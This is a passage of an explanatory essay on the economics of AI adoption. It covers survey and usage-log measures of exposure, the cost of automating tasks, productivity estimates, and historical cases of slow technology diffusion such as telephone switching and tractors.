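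According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, when the Census rate was about 24 percent. The higher figure appears to come from Ramp, a business payment card company whose customers are unlikely to be typical. Firms can also pay for tools they don't use, or use free ones.

Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate matched that figure by the end of June. In the Census study, firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months, and the rate was between 20.6 and 21.8 percent from mid-May to late July. These forecasts look only six months ahead, but they reflect firms' intentions, which exposure ratings leave out.

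### How many workers use it

Surveys of workers show higher AI use than surveys of firms. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed American workers and found that 26 percent used generative AI in their jobs in late 2024 and 43 percent in early 2026 (cited in Henseke 2026, *From Exposure to Adoption*).

At about the time of the second figure, only 32 percent of workers worked for firms that reported using AI. More workers seem to use AI than work for firms that report using it. Part of the difference must come from the surveys, which ask different questions and cover different periods. But employees can also use a chatbot without telling anyone, so the person who fills in the Census form may not know. Henseke cites German research that found this kind of informal, worker-led adoption.

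In the 43 percent, someone who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The share of hours must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower, as in the first invented economy.

European figures vary even more with the wording of the question. Henseke uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, based on in-person interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of that year. Twelve percent used generative AI at work, with national rates ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In another European survey, from 2024 and 2025, 30 percent said they had used any "AI-powered tools" in the previous year.

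Henseke also compared the worker survey with the EU statistical office's survey of firms. Among employees in the kinds of firm that the office surveys, 13.8 percent used generative AI, while 13.5 percent of the firms used some form of AI. Henseke takes this as a sign that the worker survey is reliable, and the two measures are correlated across industries and countries. But the near match between the totals is partly a coincidence, because one counts people and the other counts firms.

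### Observed use and theoretical exposure

Surveys rarely record which tasks people use AI for. AI companies have that information in their logs, and Massenkoff and McCrory used Anthropic's logs to compare actual use with the theoretical ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. Those ratings identify tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time.

Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if enough work-related traffic on Claude involves it. A covered task counts fully if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude helps a person do it. They then average across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes, and call the result observed exposure.

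In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94 percent and observed exposure was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers were at 67 percent. Thirty percent of all workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

The 33 percent is a weighted share of tasks and cannot be converted into a share of hours, so it does not measure how much computing work machines do. If a job has ten tasks of equal length, and Claude does two automatically and helps people with three more, its observed exposure is (2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 35 percent, even though half of its tasks appear in the logs. A task also counts as covered once traffic passes a minimum, whether a tenth of the people in the occupation use Claude for it or nearly all of them do.

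The gap between 94 and 33 percent shows that much feasible work does not appear in Claude's logs. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest several reasons, including limits of the models, legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the results. For example, they agree with the rating that a language model alone could speed up authorising a drug refill at a pharmacy, but they have never seen Claude do it.

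Some of the missing work may be done with other AI systems, since Anthropic's data doesn't cover a lawyer who uses ChatGPT or a bank that has its own system. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how much the choice of vendor can matter. People in computer and mathematical occupations hold 3.4 percent of American jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

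Yin and Ogut rebuilt the measure ten times, using logs from Claude's consumer and business services at different dates and from Microsoft's Copilot. They kept everything else the same, including the statistical model and the ratings of tasks. Estimates of how exposure had affected employment since 2022 differed by a factor of 1.9. Switching from Claude's consumer service to its business service reversed the sign of the estimated effect. The two services run the same family of models, so Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences in who uses them.

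They propose a partial correction that adjusts an occupation's score for how over- or under-represented it is in the logs. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that official forecasts of job growth were lower for occupations with higher observed exposure. The correction makes this association 45 percent smaller. It cannot account for differences within an occupation, and the accountants who use Claude may do different work from those who don't. It also cannot recover work that no longer appears in the logs, such as a task that a firm has handed to another system.

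### Work that people hand to agents

A conversation with a chatbot may be a casual experiment, but setting up an *agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step work with limited supervision, takes more commitment because someone has to write down what it should do. To find work that people had deliberately handed over, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected agent instruction files from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They had about 888,000 files after removing duplicates, non-English files and files unrelated to work.

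They then used a language model to measure how similar each file's description was to each of about 18,000 tasks in the O*NET database. An occupation scores highly if its tasks resemble many of the files. Programmers, software testers and management analysts scored near the top, and oral surgeons, roofers and dental hygienists scored near the bottom.

These scores match what AI could do more closely than what people do with it. They have a rank correlation of 0.56 with a rating of technical capability, 0.47 with the language-model ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, and 0.26 with observed use of Claude, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Lee and colleagues think this is because people build an agent only where the technology can reliably do the work, while trying a chatbot requires almost no investment. Occupations that require a master's degree or more score lower than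 their exposure would suggest, possibly because their work is hard to specify in advance or because professionals prefer to keep control.

A simpler explanation for the high correlation with capability is that the score, like the ratings it agrees with, matches text about technology to text about tasks. The method never observes who wrote a file or what job they have. If a programmer publishes instructions for drafting a business plan, the score for management analysts rises even if no management analyst uses an agent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score captures the potential for agents to take over tasks more than current use. Despite its title, the study is better evidence about what people write agents for than about who delegates work to them.

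They also compared their scores with Frey and Osborne's. They divided occupations into high and low groups on each measure and found that the two high groups had an overlap of 0.33, meaning that a third of the occupations in at least one of the groups were in both. The expected overlap would also be a third if each group contained half of all occupations and the two measures were unrelated. So although they describe the result as a sharp difference, the older ratings seem almost unrelated to where people are building agents, rather than inversely related.

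### Who adopts, and how much

Exposure to language models predicts fairly well who uses them. Henseke sorted European workers into five groups by the exposure of their occupation and found that 1.5 percent of the least exposed group and nearly 25 percent of the most exposed used generative AI. The pattern held in almost all of the 35 countries and remained after adjusting for education, computer use, industry and workplace size, though these adjustments roughly halved the effect of exposure. Similarly, in Anthropic's logs, about 97 percent of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed was on tasks rated feasible, even though only about half of all tasks have that rating.

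Three-quarters of workers in the most exposed group did not use generative AI. Exposure, age, sex, country and whether someone was born abroad together account for about 15 percent of the variation in individual use. Adding education, computer use, industry and other features of the job brings this to 23 percent. Low figures are normal for yes-or-no outcomes, but other factors could still have a large influence.

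Within occupations, exposure was more likely to lead to use if workers had a degree, did more analytical work or had a say in how their workplace was run. In the most exposed occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI. Countries differed even more. In Romania and Portugal, people in highly exposed occupations rarely used it, although Henseke gave each occupation the same exposure score in every country. The strongest predictor of how far exposure led to use in a country was the share of workers who used a computer almost all the time.

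Exposure is a much weaker guide to how much people use AI. The European survey covers only whether they use it. Between late 2024 and early 2026, the share of American workers using generative AI rose from 26 to 43 percent. An exposure rating fixed in 2023 cannot explain that rise, though it might still predict which occupations led it. Ratings also don't distinguish a firm that uses AI for one business function from one that has rebuilt its operations around it.

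The evidence on whether AI has taken over tasks is weaker still. European workers who used generative AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar workers to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. This could mean that AI changed their jobs, or that people whose jobs were already changing were quicker to try it. To separate the two, Henseke compared broad occupational groups across countries. If AI was changing jobs, highly exposed occupations should have changed most where AI use was high. He found no clearly detectable effect on either measure. The survey took place less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and its question about tasks covered all technology, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

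## When automating a feasible task pays

In 2024, most European workers in highly exposed occupations did not use generative AI. Some of their employers were probably just slow to adopt it, but for others the technology would have cost more than the labour it saved. Firms in the second group are right to leave these tasks to people until costs or wages change.

### The firm's decision

Consider a task that a firm repeats many times, such as processing invoices. Automating it pays if

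F/Q + R + K + pL < W

W is the labour cost of a person processing one invoice. On the other side, F is the cost of setting up a system and maintaining it over its life, Q is the number of invoices it will process in that time, R is the cost of running it for one invoice, and K is the cost of checking the result. The last term is the expected cost of errors, where p is the extra share of invoices the system gets wrong compared with a person and L is the cost of each mistake.

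Set-up includes connecting the system to the firm's other software, preparing data and training staff. This cost doesn't depend on the number of invoices, so F/Q shrinks as volume grows, while the other terms stay roughly the same. Running costs are computing or a supplier's fee. The cost of checking is mostly people's time, and a firm that checks less will miss more errors. That is acceptable if an error means a late payment, but not if it means a missed tumour. If the machine is more accurate than people, p is negative, which favours automation.

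In this invented example, a clerk costs $4 per invoice, and a system to replace that work costs $200,000 over five years, plus 10 cents per invoice to run. Having a clerk check a sample of the system's work adds an average of 90 cents per invoice. The system makes one more error per 100 invoices than the clerk, and each error costs $50. One firm handles 5,000 invoices a year and another handles 100,000.

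| Cost per invoice | 5,000 a year | 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and maintenance | $8.00 | $0.40 |
| Running | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Checking | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Errors | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $9.50 | $1.90 |
| Clerk | $4.00 | $4.00 |

Automation saves the large firm $2.10 per invoice, or about $1 million over five years, but would lose the small firm $5.50 per invoice. The break-even point is 16,000 invoices a year. Free computing would not make automation pay for the small firm, because running the system accounts for only 10 cents of its $9.50 cost per invoice. The cost of checking can rule out automation at any scale. If a clerk had to read every invoice closely, at $3.50 each, the large firm's cost per invoice would rise to $4.50, and it would do better to keep its clerks.

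Lower wages also make automation less attractive, so a task can be worth automating in one country and not in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge whether current technology could credibly take over a significant part of each of 18,797 tasks under local conditions in 124 economies. In low-income economies, 43 percent of tasks passed this test under American conditions but failed it under local ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income economies. Wages are only one of the differences, since poorer countries also have less machinery and fewer digital records. The ratings are also a model's judgements, not cost data.

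### What vision systems would cost

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for computer vision, software that interprets images. They chose vision because researchers had already measured how the cost of such systems rises with accuracy. They searched the O*NET database by hand and found 414 tasks in American businesses outside farming that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products on an assembly line or examining medical scans.

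Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would replace workers only with a system as accurate as the workers. This simplifies the inequality, because such a system adds no error cost and needs no extra checking. The cost of reliability is included in F instead. To find the accuracy each task requires, they surveyed people who knew the work and got an average of nine answers per task. The required accuracy determines how many labelled images the firm must collect, and the number of images determines most of the computing needed for training. In their formula, halving the error rate takes roughly 300 times as many images.

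Engineering costs came from a case study of a single forecasting project, which cost $1,765,000 to build over six months and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with future costs discounted at 5 percent a year, that comes to about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing. At the prices Svanberg and colleagues used, enough computing to match a full-time worker's hours costs only about $800 a year.

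In their example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save $14,000 a year. At these engineering costs, the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

Most vision tasks, like the bakery's, were not worth automating. Thirty-six percent of jobs include at least one task that a vision system might do, but only 8 percent include one that the employer would profit from automating. The tasks worth automating accounted for 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks, or 0.4 percent of all pay in the economy. Large employers account for most of that. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9 percent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

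The result does not depend much on any single assumption. Svanberg and colleagues tried cutting engineering costs by 80 percent, halving data costs and relaxing the required accuracy, and no single change raised the share above 33 percent. If each system were worth twice as much as the worker it replaced, the share would be 30 percent. In a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, only 49 percent of the work was worth automating, because each firm has so little of any one task.

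Scale makes much more difference. If one supplier built a single system for each task and sold access to every firm in the country, 88 percent of vision work would be worth automating. A supplier that served only one industry could achieve most of that gain. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that the gain will come quickly, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound scans, firms may refuse to share their data, and a supplier has to win customers one by one.

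They also simulated falling costs. If the full cost of a system fell by half every year from 2022, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026, though people would still be cheaper for some tasks in 2042. If costs fell by 10 percent a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. They used an estimate that computing was getting 22 percent cheaper a year, but the costs of data and engineers' time do not follow the price of computing. In Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI*, members of the team therefore predict a burst of automation where it already pays, followed by a slower phase that depends on cheaper systems or new business models.

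The 23 percent is a rough estimate. It assigns every task the same engineering cost, taken from a forecasting project that did not involve images. About 40 percent of the tasks need accuracy above 95 percent, but the data behind the cost formula only go up to 95 percent. The estimate also assumes that firms don't reorganise their work, and it counts only systems that replace people.

### Stopping short of full automation

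A firm can also buy a less accurate system and keep people for what it cannot do. Li and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, added this option for the same vision tasks. In simplified notation, the firm's cost is

C = B × (1 − v × s) + A(s)

Here B is the wage bill for the task and v is the part of the task that depends on seeing. The firm chooses s, the share of the visual work that the system takes over, and A(s) is the cost of a system that can do that share. Raising s cuts the wage bill at a steady rate, but A(s) rises increasingly steeply. The firm should stop raising s when the next increase would cost more than it saves in wages.

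To connect accuracy with working time, Li and colleagues treat a visual task as narrowing down possibilities. Suppose a radiologist starts with 64 equally likely findings. Each yes-or-no decision halves the list, so reaching a single finding takes six decisions. A system that reliably cuts the list to four leaves two decisions, so it has done four of the six and s is 67 percent. The idea that time grows in proportion to the uncertainty removed comes from psychology experiments in which people choose between options.

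They measured costs by training an image-recognition model in 80 set-ups. For a task with two possible answers, a small system could replace 80 percent of the visual labour, and one that needed about 100 times as much computing to train could replace 91 percent. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same increase in computing raised the share from 35 to 75 percent. A cheap system therefore provides most of the benefit on simple tasks, and the rest of the benefit is expensive to obtain.

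Whether the remainder is worth buying depends on the volume of work. Suppose the whole task is visual and a firm can choose between three systems. The costs are hypothetical and do not change with the amount of work.

| Labour replaced | Cost of system | Net saving on $200,000 of wages | Net saving on $2 million of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20,000 | $140,000 | $1,580,000 |
| 91% | $45,000 | $137,000 | $1,775,000 |
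| 100% | $150,000 | $50,000 | $1,850,000 |

The smaller firm does best with the cheapest system and some remaining staff, while the larger one should automate everything.

Li and colleagues' estimates follow the same pattern. When each firm builds its own systems, about 11 percent of pay for vision work is worth automating, 8.4 points of it partially and 2.4 fully. When one supplier serves the whole economy, 95.8 percent of pay for vision work is worth automating fully. They conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome, but their figures support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. If suppliers can spread the cost across a whole industry, people keep little of the visual work. But vision is a small part of most jobs, so even then less than 4 percent of all American pay is worth automating this way.

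The model probably also underestimates the cost of partial automation. It treats the machine's work and the person's as interchangeable, so a radiologist who receives a shortlist spends time only on the choices that remain. In practice, the radiologist may have to check that the right answer is on the list. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate only when the radiologists could combine the predictions with what they knew about the patient.

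### From exposed tasks to a gain under 1 percent

Acemoglu used the share of tasks worth automating to estimate AI's effect on *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs together. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applies the same method and breaks it into four factors:

Gain in TFP = share of the economy exposed × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saved on those tasks × labour's share of their total cost

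Acemoglu's first two factors, 20 percent and Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent, multiply to 4.6 percent, so tasks worth automating produce $4.60 of every $100 of economic output. In the 2024 version of his paper, Acemoglu put the productivity gain over ten years at no more than 0.71 percent, which implies that these tasks become about 15 percent cheaper. AI would make them that much cheaper if it cut labour costs by a quarter and labour made up about 60 percent of the cost of the tasks. Fifteen percent of $4.60 is about 70 cents, so the economy could produce the same $100 of output with about 70 cents less labour and capital. Spread over ten years, the gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

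Acemoglu thinks even this is probably too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is easy to recognise. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success, so he expects smaller savings on them.

Acemoglu's figure for exposed tasks is also open to question. *GPTs are GPTs* has a second rating that groups tasks by how much of the work AI could do and scores each group from 0 to 1. The group scored 0.5 contains tasks where AI could do between 50 and 90 percent of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read that score as exactly 50 percent and left the whole group out. Arnon includes it and gives more weight to the group above, which raises the exposed share from 20 to 40 percent of the economy. He also allows for savings that grow over time and estimates a TFP gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

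The studies behind the savings factor measure less than the inequality requires. Arnon's average of 25 percent comes from seven studies of particular tools, with gains ranging from about 10 to 55 percent. Most of them measured how much faster people worked or how many tasks they completed. One found that help with writing CVs made applicants 8 percent more likely to get hired, which is not a cost saving. The results also don't subtract the cost of buying the tool, setting it up or training staff.

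### A cost share borrowed from computer vision

Acemoglu and Arnon both apply the 23 percent figure from computer vision to language models, which have different costs. In Svanberg and colleagues' study, a firm that wants a vision system adapts a general model to its task with its own images, whereas a firm that wants help drafting letters can rent a language model that already does this. Svanberg and colleagues think their approach still applies to language, but point out that language models transfer more easily between settings and that firms already have plenty of text for adapting them.

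The vision study also includes higher shares that may fit rented models better. The table applies them to both exposure estimates and uses a cost saving of 15.4 percent, a more exact value of the saving implied by Acemoglu's result.

| Exposed tasks worth automating | Gain if 20% of the economy is exposed | Gain if 40% is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (each firm builds its own) | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 49% (bare-bones set-up) | 1.5% | 3.0% |
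| 88% (one shared system per task) | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The gain changes nearly eightfold while the assumed saving per task stays the same. The higher rows are not necessarily closer to the truth, because Svanberg and colleagues assumed that each system would be as accurate as a person. People often have to check a rented language model's work, and for tasks where errors are expensive, checking could keep the share low even if the software were free.

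Another option is to look at what people already use AI for instead of estimating which tasks are profitable to automate. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with an estimate that Anthropic published in January 2026. Both cover a little under a fifth of the wage bill, but Anthropic estimates a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year. Two assumptions explain almost all of the difference. Acemoglu assumes that a one-hour task takes about 45 minutes with AI, while Anthropic's figures, from conversations with Claude in late 2025, imply about six minutes. Acemoglu also assumes that firms will automate only about one in four of the tasks that AI could do, while Anthropic assumes that if people use AI for a task, it is profitable to do so.

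That proof is weaker than it sounds, because someone with a monthly subscription pays nothing extra to try a task, so their use shows only that it seemed worth trying. The conversation may also leave out the time they spend checking the answer. After adjustments, the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points a year, still at least ten times Acemoglu's. Claude has become faster since the 2022 and 2023 experiments that Acemoglu relied on, so some of the gap is real progress.

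### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

Falling prices are another reason to expect more tasks to be worth automating than in 2024. Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The price per token for a model of given ability has fallen steeply since ChatGPT appeared. But firms have moved to agents and to models that reason at length, which use many more tokens per task, so the cost of a finished task can rise even as the price per token falls.

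Suppose a chatbot answers a customer's question with 2,000 tokens, which cost 2 cents at $10 per million. Two years later, tokens cost $1 per million, but the firm now uses an agent that looks up the customer's account, tries several fixes and writes a reply. Each attempt takes 200,000 tokens and costs 20 cents. If half the attempts fail and the agent has to start again, a finished case costs 40 cents on average. The computing for each case then costs 20 times as much, even though the price of a token has fallen by 90 percent.

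The firm could now get the original chatbot answer for a fifth of a cent, so any task that was worth automating before is still worth automating. It pays 40 cents for the agent because the agent can resolve cases that the chatbot could not. That is worthwhile if the labour the agent saves is worth more than 40 cents, and the agent could save much more labour than the chatbot did. An agent that costs $50 per job is worth using if it saves an engineer a day, but not if it saves a clerk ten minutes.

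In the inequality, R is the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts. Token prices are published, but R also depends on how often the system fails at a firm's own work, and firms rarely publish those failure rates. A forecast based on token prices alone will therefore overstate how quickly new tasks become profitable.

Checking can matter more than either figure. If a person in the example spends three minutes checking each attempt at $40 an hour, checking costs $4 per finished case, ten times as much as the computing. Free tokens would cut the total only from $4.40 to $4. A more reliable agent that succeeded at the first attempt would cut it to $2.20 at the same price per token. Better models therefore make some tasks profitable to automate that cheaper models would not.

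### New tasks and new products

Acemoglu's calculation measures savings on work that people already do. It omits new tasks, which he and Restrepo credit with much of the past growth in demand for labour. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes this omission its main complaint, arguing that he claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Acemoglu has not become more optimistic. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), he dismissed talk of AI automating every job.

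The omission matters more in longer projections. In ten years, most people will still be doing recognisable versions of today's tasks, so the cost of those tasks is a reasonable starting point. Arnon's longest projection covers 50 years, and today's tasks are a poor guide to what people will be doing by then.

Arnon acknowledges that his estimate leaves out new products, new tasks and changes in quality, some of which could be for the worse. It also leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, which he thinks could raise or lower productivity. If an AI tool halves the time a chemist needs to find a better battery material, the formula includes the hours saved but not the value of the better batteries.

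## Why profitable technologies spread slowly

A cost comparison like the one for invoices shows whether automation would be profitable for a firm today, but not when the firm will adopt it. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual users. Economists disagree about why. Some think ignorance, habit or the trouble of reorganising keeps firms from adopting profitable technologies. Others think the technology is not profitable for most firms until late in its spread.

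### The shape of the curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of users over time looks like a stretched S. Economists describe it with the logistic formula:

Share in year t = c / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here c is the ceiling, the share of possible users who will eventually adopt the technology, b is the speed, and m is the midpoint, the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Adoption takes about 4.4/b years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which is nearly 15 years at a speed of 0.3 and just over seven at 0.6.

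The table follows three invented technologies that 1 percent of firms use in year 0.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, speed 0.3 | Ceiling 100%, speed 0.6 | Ceiling 40%, speed 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4% | 17% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 80% | 14% |
| 15 | 48% | 99% | 28% |
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 36% |
| 30 | 99% | 100% | 40% |

The faster technology takes ten years to reach the level that the slower one reaches in 20. The ceiling matters just as much in the end but has little visible effect at first. After five years, the first and third technologies have both reached 4 percent of firms, although one will eventually reach every firm and the other only 40 percent. Anyone who fits a curve to the first few years of data is therefore mostly guessing the ceiling.

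### Learning from other users, or gaining different amounts

One explanation of the S-shape is that technologies spread like infections. In these "epidemic" models, a firm becomes more likely to adopt a technology as more firms around it do, because their experience makes the decision less uncertain. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1961) studied twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways, most of which required firms to buy new equipment. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reviews his work and the models that followed.

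Suppose the speed is 0.3 and every firm will eventually adopt. When 1 percent of firms use the technology, the share grows by about 0.3 percentage points a year (0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99), because there are few users to learn from. At 50 percent it grows by 7.5 points a year. At 90 percent it grows by only 2.7, because few firms remain to persuade. Multiplying the speed by the share of firms that have adopted and the share that have not gives the growth rate of a logistic curve.

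The other explanation is profit. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied a higher-yielding seed that farmers in some parts of the United States took up years before others. He fitted logistic curves to adoption in each state and in smaller districts, and asked why their starting dates, speeds and ceilings differed. The starting dates depended on seed producers, who had to breed hybrids suited to each area and entered first where they expected to profit most. He explained the speeds and ceilings at least partly by how much farmers gained by switching. Many farmers in late areas had to wait because nobody was yet selling seed that suited their land.

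Griliches later pointed out that time in his curve is "essentially exogenous". His curve shows adoption rising over the years but does not explain why one farmer adopted before a neighbour. Other economists have since explained such differences with models in which firms vary in size, skills or costs, and each adopts when the technology becomes profitable for it.

These differences can produce an S-shaped adoption curve without any learning. Suppose a machine saves firms an average of $50,000 a year, and the savings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000. The machine costs $80,000 a year to use at first, and the cost falls by $5,000 every year. If each firm adopts as soon as the saving exceeds the cost, 2 percent of firms have the machine at the start, 16 percent after three years, 50 percent after six, 84 percent after nine and 98 percent after twelve.

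The S-shape is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. Griliches (1960) reported similar curves for combine harvesters, corn pickers and balers, and noted that others had found them for doctors' use of new drugs. Which explanation is right still matters in practice, because a demonstration will speed up adoption if firms are waiting to hear from other users, but not if the machine costs them more than it saves. In that case, only a better or cheaper machine will speed it up.

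### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a given country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries, the average lag was 45 years.

Records often do not show when a country began to use a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. In their model, use grows fast while the first versions are arriving and more slowly once many versions are in use. If growth is slowing faster in one country than in another with similar income, it must have started more recently there. Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier draft of the paper, which found an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35, explains the method with steam and motor ships. It dates their adoption to 1813 in the United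 States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags run from 25 to 171 years.

These are the dates that best fit the growth of each fleet, not the dates when the first ship arrived. In the draft, the method produced implausible dates, such as adoption more than ten years before invention, for nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and Comin and Hobijn set those cases aside.

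Countries have adopted newer technologies much sooner after their invention. According to the draft, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster on average. Some of this trend may come from the data, which end in 2003, so the average leaves out the long lags of countries that had not adopted the internet by then. But the trend was almost the same for technologies invented before 1950 as for later ones, and the cut-off affects the older ones much less.

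Later estimates are similar. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimated an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies. Fink and colleagues estimated 41 years for 31 technologies, and found that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those since 2000. The same concern about recent technologies applies to the 15-year figure.

Both studies separate a technology's arrival from its intensity of use, and the findings on intensity are less encouraging. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that diffusion no longer follows an S-curve once intensity is included. The S-curve describes the share of people who use a technology, and people can keep using it more after everyone has it.

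### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

Differences between countries in income, skills and capital explain some of these lags. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied a case where few of these obstacles applied. AT&T dominated American telephone service from the 1880s to the 1980s. It had capital, capable managers and a huge market, made its own equipment, and knew about automatic switching early on, but it still took until 1978 to automate that one task.

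Early telephones had no dial, so callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that made these connections automatically.

Small independent telephone companies were the first to buy Strowger's machines, especially for rural exchanges where they struggled to provide 24-hour service. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it would not save much money or improve service. Its operators were fast and accurate, and the machines took about another decade to match them. In 1917 AT&T advised its local companies to automate in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

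AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of the system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the first 30 years of delay partly to the machines and partly to the rest of AT&T's business, which was designed around operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Telephone numbers in big cities began with the name of an exchange, and callers could not dial it until AT&T put letters on the dial and let them enter the first three letters of the name. The company also needed new handsets, new directories and sometimes new buildings. It had to persuade sceptical local managers, teach customers to dial and get regulators to approve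 new prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe this problem with a model in which one task, here switching, feeds into every other activity. Automating a task saves money. Connected tasks also work better together if both are manual or both are automatic. In simplified form, the cost of one activity is

1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks that are automated) − β (only if the two tasks match)

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when billing and switching are both manual. Automating only switching saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 gained from the match, so the cost rises to 0.90. Automating both tasks cuts it to 0.65. With these numbers, the firm should change everything or nothing, and changing everything takes a much larger investment. The model shows why a firm might keep its operators even when the machine is cheaper at the task itself. It does not show how much of the 30 years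 this explains, since the machines were improving throughout.

Automating the rest of the network took almost 60 more years, and the Great Depression and the Second World War were too short to explain that. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the size of local markets. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000, while a city with 45,000 has more than a billion, about 2,000 times as many. Manual switching therefore became unmanageable in the city long before it did in the town.

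To test this explanation, they used more than 26,000 newspaper pages and AT&T's records to find when cities switched to dial service. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their sample had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31 percent of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller ones. AT&T had also complained of rising wages and a shortage of operators, but cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch earlier.

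The number of operators in a city fell by nearly half after the switch, a smaller drop than engineers had forecast for switching. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and they hired more clerks and mechanics.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might explain why it automated slowly. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded it for investing in equipment, and that manual switching was limiting its growth. They add that Britain and Australia were just as slow. Both opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual one until 1976, and Australia until 1991. But state-owned monopolies ran those systems, so the comparison is stronger evidence against American regulation as the cause than against a lack of competition. AT&T's small rivals did adopt automatic switching first, though that may be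 because they had more trouble staffing their switchboards at night.

### Tractors and the case for waiting

American farmers adopted the tractor between about 1910 and 1960, and economists long thought they did so too slowly. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one. Prices seemed to support this view. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers were buying them much faster.

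Manuelli and Seshadri argue that this comparison ignores changes in tractor quality and farm wages. From data on the prices and features of almost every model, they estimate that average tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses takes more labour than working with a tractor, so higher wages made horses expensive to use.

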